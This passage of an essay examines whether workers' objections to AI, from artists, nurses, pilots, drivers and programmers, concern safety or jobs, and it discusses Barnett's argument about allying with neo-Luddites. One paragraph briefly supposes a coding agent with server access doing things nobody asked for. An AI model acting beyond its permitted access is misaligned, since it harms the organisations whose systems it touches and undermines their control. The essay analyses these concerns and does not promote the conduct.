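For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattooists. Of these, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. The percentages can't represent artists in general, because the researchers recruited mainly through social media and their own contacts, and told people the survey was about effects on the workplace. They warn that this may have attracted artists with strong negative views.

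One illustrator in the survey had tried the tools and found that they "consistently failed to produce useable results", a complaint that a better generator would resolve. Another stopped using Midjourney, an image generator, on learning that its makers had taken artists' work without permission. A licence would resolve that objection, but better pictures wouldn't. An art director said his employer had fired him, and neither change would get his job back. Across the survey, 80% believed they were competing with generative AI, and 54% thought it had reduced their income.

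Most of these aren't safety objections, since an ugly poster doesn't hurt anyone. A scientific illustrator could raise a safety objection, because an artery drawn wrongly in a surgical textbook might lead to a patient being harmed. A comics artist complained that generated pictures look terrible and that part of the public doesn't care. If he is right, employers can replace artists long before the pictures are good, as in the case of the careless publisher.

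Some artists object to uses of generative AI that no technical improvement could make acceptable. The American artist Keith Haring, who died of AIDS, left one of his last works unfinished to represent the lives the disease had interrupted. In late 2023 somebody used generative AI to complete it and posted the result online. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the anger that followed, and a flawless completion in Haring's style would have been just as offensive.

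Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists. Many valued making art with and for other people and thought that generative AI leaves those relationships out. Their answers also show that refusing a tool is different from disliking it. Eight never used generative AI, but one of those eight felt neutral about it, while another artist strongly disliked it but occasionally used it. Some saw artistic possibilities in the surreal pictures that image generators can produce, so a generator that made fewer strange mistakes might be less useful to them.

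### Nurses and pilots

In early 2026 about 15,000 New York nurses went on strike. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, reports that some carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse" and "Pay me like one of your AI robots". The first sign addresses patients, while the second is about pay. National Nurses United, to which the New York union belongs, complains of bias, false alarms and missed signs of illness, but it doesn't reject AI altogether.

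Nurses at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system won a 12% pay rise over three years, hiring quotas and, for the first time, safeguards on AI. According to The Lamp, an Australian nurses' magazine, a nurse's clinical judgement can now override advice from AI, and nurses can raise concerns about it without fear of reprisals. These safeguards address a safety objection by protecting patients from bad advice, but they wouldn't stop a hospital from employing fewer nurses, although the hiring quotas might.

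In July the Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses whose job was to show insurers that patients needed their treatment. The union blamed software from Datavant. In *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, Thubron quotes a union official who said that the layoffs broke the nurses' new contract and should worry patients too. The hospital called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

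Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for almost 40 years, was one of the 12. "We're not against technology", she said. "The issue is with new tech without evidence." That is a safety objection, and the hospital could answer it with evidence. Even a paperwork program can hurt a patient if the case it prepares is poor and the insurer refuses to pay. The hospital could compare how often insurers refused before and after the change, and how often they reversed the decision on appeal. If refusals hadn't risen, Shuler would have much less reason to worry about patients, but she and her colleagues would still be out of work.

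Losing skilled workers can itself make a system less safe. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* quotes Joe-Ann Fergus, who runs the Massachusetts Nurses Association, as saying that newer clinicians who use AI early risk losing their skills. If so, nurses' right to override an AI system's advice will protect patients less each year, because fewer nurses will be able to tell when the advice is wrong. A hospital could test this by asking newer and experienced nurses to assess the same cases without the software.

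Pilots' unions raise both safety and labour objections to plans to leave one pilot alone at the controls while an airliner is cruising. Their members would lose work, which gives airlines an excuse to ignore them. But a 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency supported their safety objection, concluding that nobody could yet show this arrangement to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

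### Taxi drivers and programmers

Suppose a taxi drivers' union opposes driverless taxis because they might crash. One test of this objection is whether the union would accept a fleet with a better safety record than its own members. Waymo's figures for serious injuries are good evidence that such a fleet can exist, at least in some cities. If the union still objects, it may have reasonable doubts about how the cars drive in snow or how few miles the figures cover, and it should say how many more miles would satisfy it. It should also support limits on tired human drivers, since they cause crashes too.

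The remedy a union requests may not show whether its objection is about safety or jobs. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, supported by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, but the governor vetoed it. The requirement might have prevented crashes, and it would have preserved jobs. Someone could have tested which mattered more to the union by asking whether it would accept trucks that were just as safe with nobody in them, if the displaced drivers kept their full pay.

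An engineer who rejects AI coding tools may think all at once that they write faulty code, that an agent with access to her company's servers will do something nobody asked for, and that her employer will need fewer engineers. As the tools improve, she should worry less about ordinary bugs and more about the agent's actions and her job. Limiting what the agent can change would help protect the servers, but not her job.

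The engineer can name findings that would change her mind about AI-written code. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. The experiment measured speed rather than faults, and the tools have changed a great deal since, so it is weak support for refusing today's tools on safety grounds. A better experiment would count the serious faults that remain after review. If she accepts a junior colleague's code after review but rejects a model's code that has passed the same review and has the same fault rate, she needs a reason other than the fault rate.

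### When the critic has something to lose

A claim isn't false because the person who makes it would profit if people believed it. But self-interest does affect how much the claim is worth as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a hospital's new software is unsafe. An independent inspector gives a warning for 90% of unsafe programs and 10% of safe ones. If she warns you about this one, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is unsafe to

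(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

Suppose that 20% of programs are unsafe, and that a union would object to 95% of the unsafe ones and 80% of the safe ones, because all of them threaten jobs. Its objection raises the chance that a program is unsafe only from 20% to 23%. This is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence that the program is safe. To judge the program, you would have to look at whatever evidence the union has, such as a list of the alarms that the software missed. An assurance from the company that sells the software is also weak evidence, because the company will call nearly all its products safe.

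Workers are often the first to see a machine fail, so they also know things that an inspector doesn't. A nurse who can report a missed alarm without fear of dismissal gives the hospital evidence it might not otherwise get. It also helps to check whether people with less at stake make the same complaint. Clients don't have illustration jobs of their own to protect, yet about a third of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey said that clients or superiors discouraged them from using generative AI, often because of copyright, quality or reputation.

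People with a stake in the outcome sometimes tamper with the evidence. Fortune (2026) describes an April survey of 2,400 office workers and executives by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, and Workplace Intelligence. It found that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI plans, and 30% of those gave fear for their jobs as the main reason. Some had deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. An employer who judged the software by that work would underestimate it. The 29% figure overstates resistance because the survey also counted the use of unapproved AI tools as sabotage.

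Many people who don't use AI at work simply prefer familiar methods, which is not a safety objection, a labour objection or a phobia. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, report that scepticism is still widespread among American workers even as more of them try AI. In polling figures summarised by Allmind, a market-analysis site, 46% of workers who had access to AI but didn't use it preferred to keep working as before, and roughly four in ten had concerns about ethics, privacy or usefulness. The same summary reports that 18% of workers thought new technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15%.

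### Barnett and the neo-Luddites

People who fear losing control of AI and people who fear losing their jobs to it might both gain from slower development. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the essay that called Yudkowsky and Soares's story unfalsifiable, advised against an alliance in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). He was responding to digital artists who had protested against AI-generated pictures in December 2022. Some of them wanted to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law.

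Barnett objected to safety advocates helping the artists pass their particular laws. He didn't object to advocates telling the artists that they also wanted a delay, for different reasons. AI development depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and a law restricting one of them changes the kind of AI that developers build. The artists wanted to restrict data because that would protect their income, so any benefit to safety would be a coincidence.

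Barnett also thought that such laws could do harm. If companies could train only on works whose copyright had expired, researchers might lose data that would help them align AI systems, and the resulting AI might resemble someone from 95 years ago. Poor rules might also be hard to replace once adopted. He preferred to wait and argue openly for laws to prevent human extinction, which he expected people to care about more as AI advanced. He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away, meaning before December 2027, because badly designed rules might then be all that anyone could get.

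Several readers replied that Barnett had misdescribed the proposal. One, who writes as scasper, said that nobody wanted to adopt the artists' whole programme, and that almost any rule that makes AI less profitable will slow the companies that are taking risks. On this view, Barnett needed to show that a rule would hinder alignment research more than everything else, and he hadn't. Lauro Langosco, who led the CoinRun experiment, argued that strict data limits would clearly slow development, while the harm to alignment was speculative. He thought that allies could limit their campaign to the goals they shared.

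Another reader, c.trout, pointed out that the artists were mostly asking for consent and payment, as musicians already did, and had not called for a complete ban on copyrighted training data. David Manheim objected that general advice about whom to work with is too abstract to help anyone choose a policy. Barnett accepted that he had been vague. He said he wouldn't fund the artists' lobbyists but wasn't asking people to refuse all collaboration.

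Later events offer little support for either side. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and it continued to train new models. So far copyright has cost AI companies money, but it has not deprived researchers of data or slowed development much.

Barnett was right that the two groups want different laws. Paying every artist would not stop an AI company from building a superintelligence, and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares favour would still let today's image generators compete with illustrators. The two groups may agree on more while AI systems improve, since both their objections get stronger. But if developers solved the control problem, safety advocates could welcome a system that outperforms people at every task, while workers would face the greatest threat to their jobs so far. Langosco's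 narrower alliance could survive this because it would need agreement on only one measure at a time, such as a rule that companies must report what their systems do.

### Whether it is all a question of who decides

Some people who reclaim the Luddite name don't think safety and labour are separate issues. Brookings argues that companies shouldn't decide alone how society uses AI, and that the important questions are who makes the decisions, who benefits and who loses. It calls for clear rules about when employers may monitor workers and when AI may replace a human decision-maker. c.trout, who also embraces the name in some of its senses, told Barnett that people should decide democratically how much nearly free entertainment is worth and how far to develop AI to get it.

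This view explains some protests that don't fit the other categories. In August 2026 National Nurses United called on hospitals to cut ties with Palantir, an American AI company (*NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, 2026). The union considers the company a threat to democracy and human rights. The nurses object to how much power the company has, so neither more accurate software nor a promise to keep every nurse employed would satisfy them.

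The New York nurses also needed bargaining power to get both their pay rise and their right to override AI, so anyone who wants either kind of protection has a reason to care who decides. But that doesn't settle what the decision should be. Workers might vote for a dangerous machine to keep their factory open, or against a safe one that would close it. A hospital committee that included nurses and patients could judge better than a software company which risks were worth taking, but its members would still need test results to know how often the software misses a tumour.
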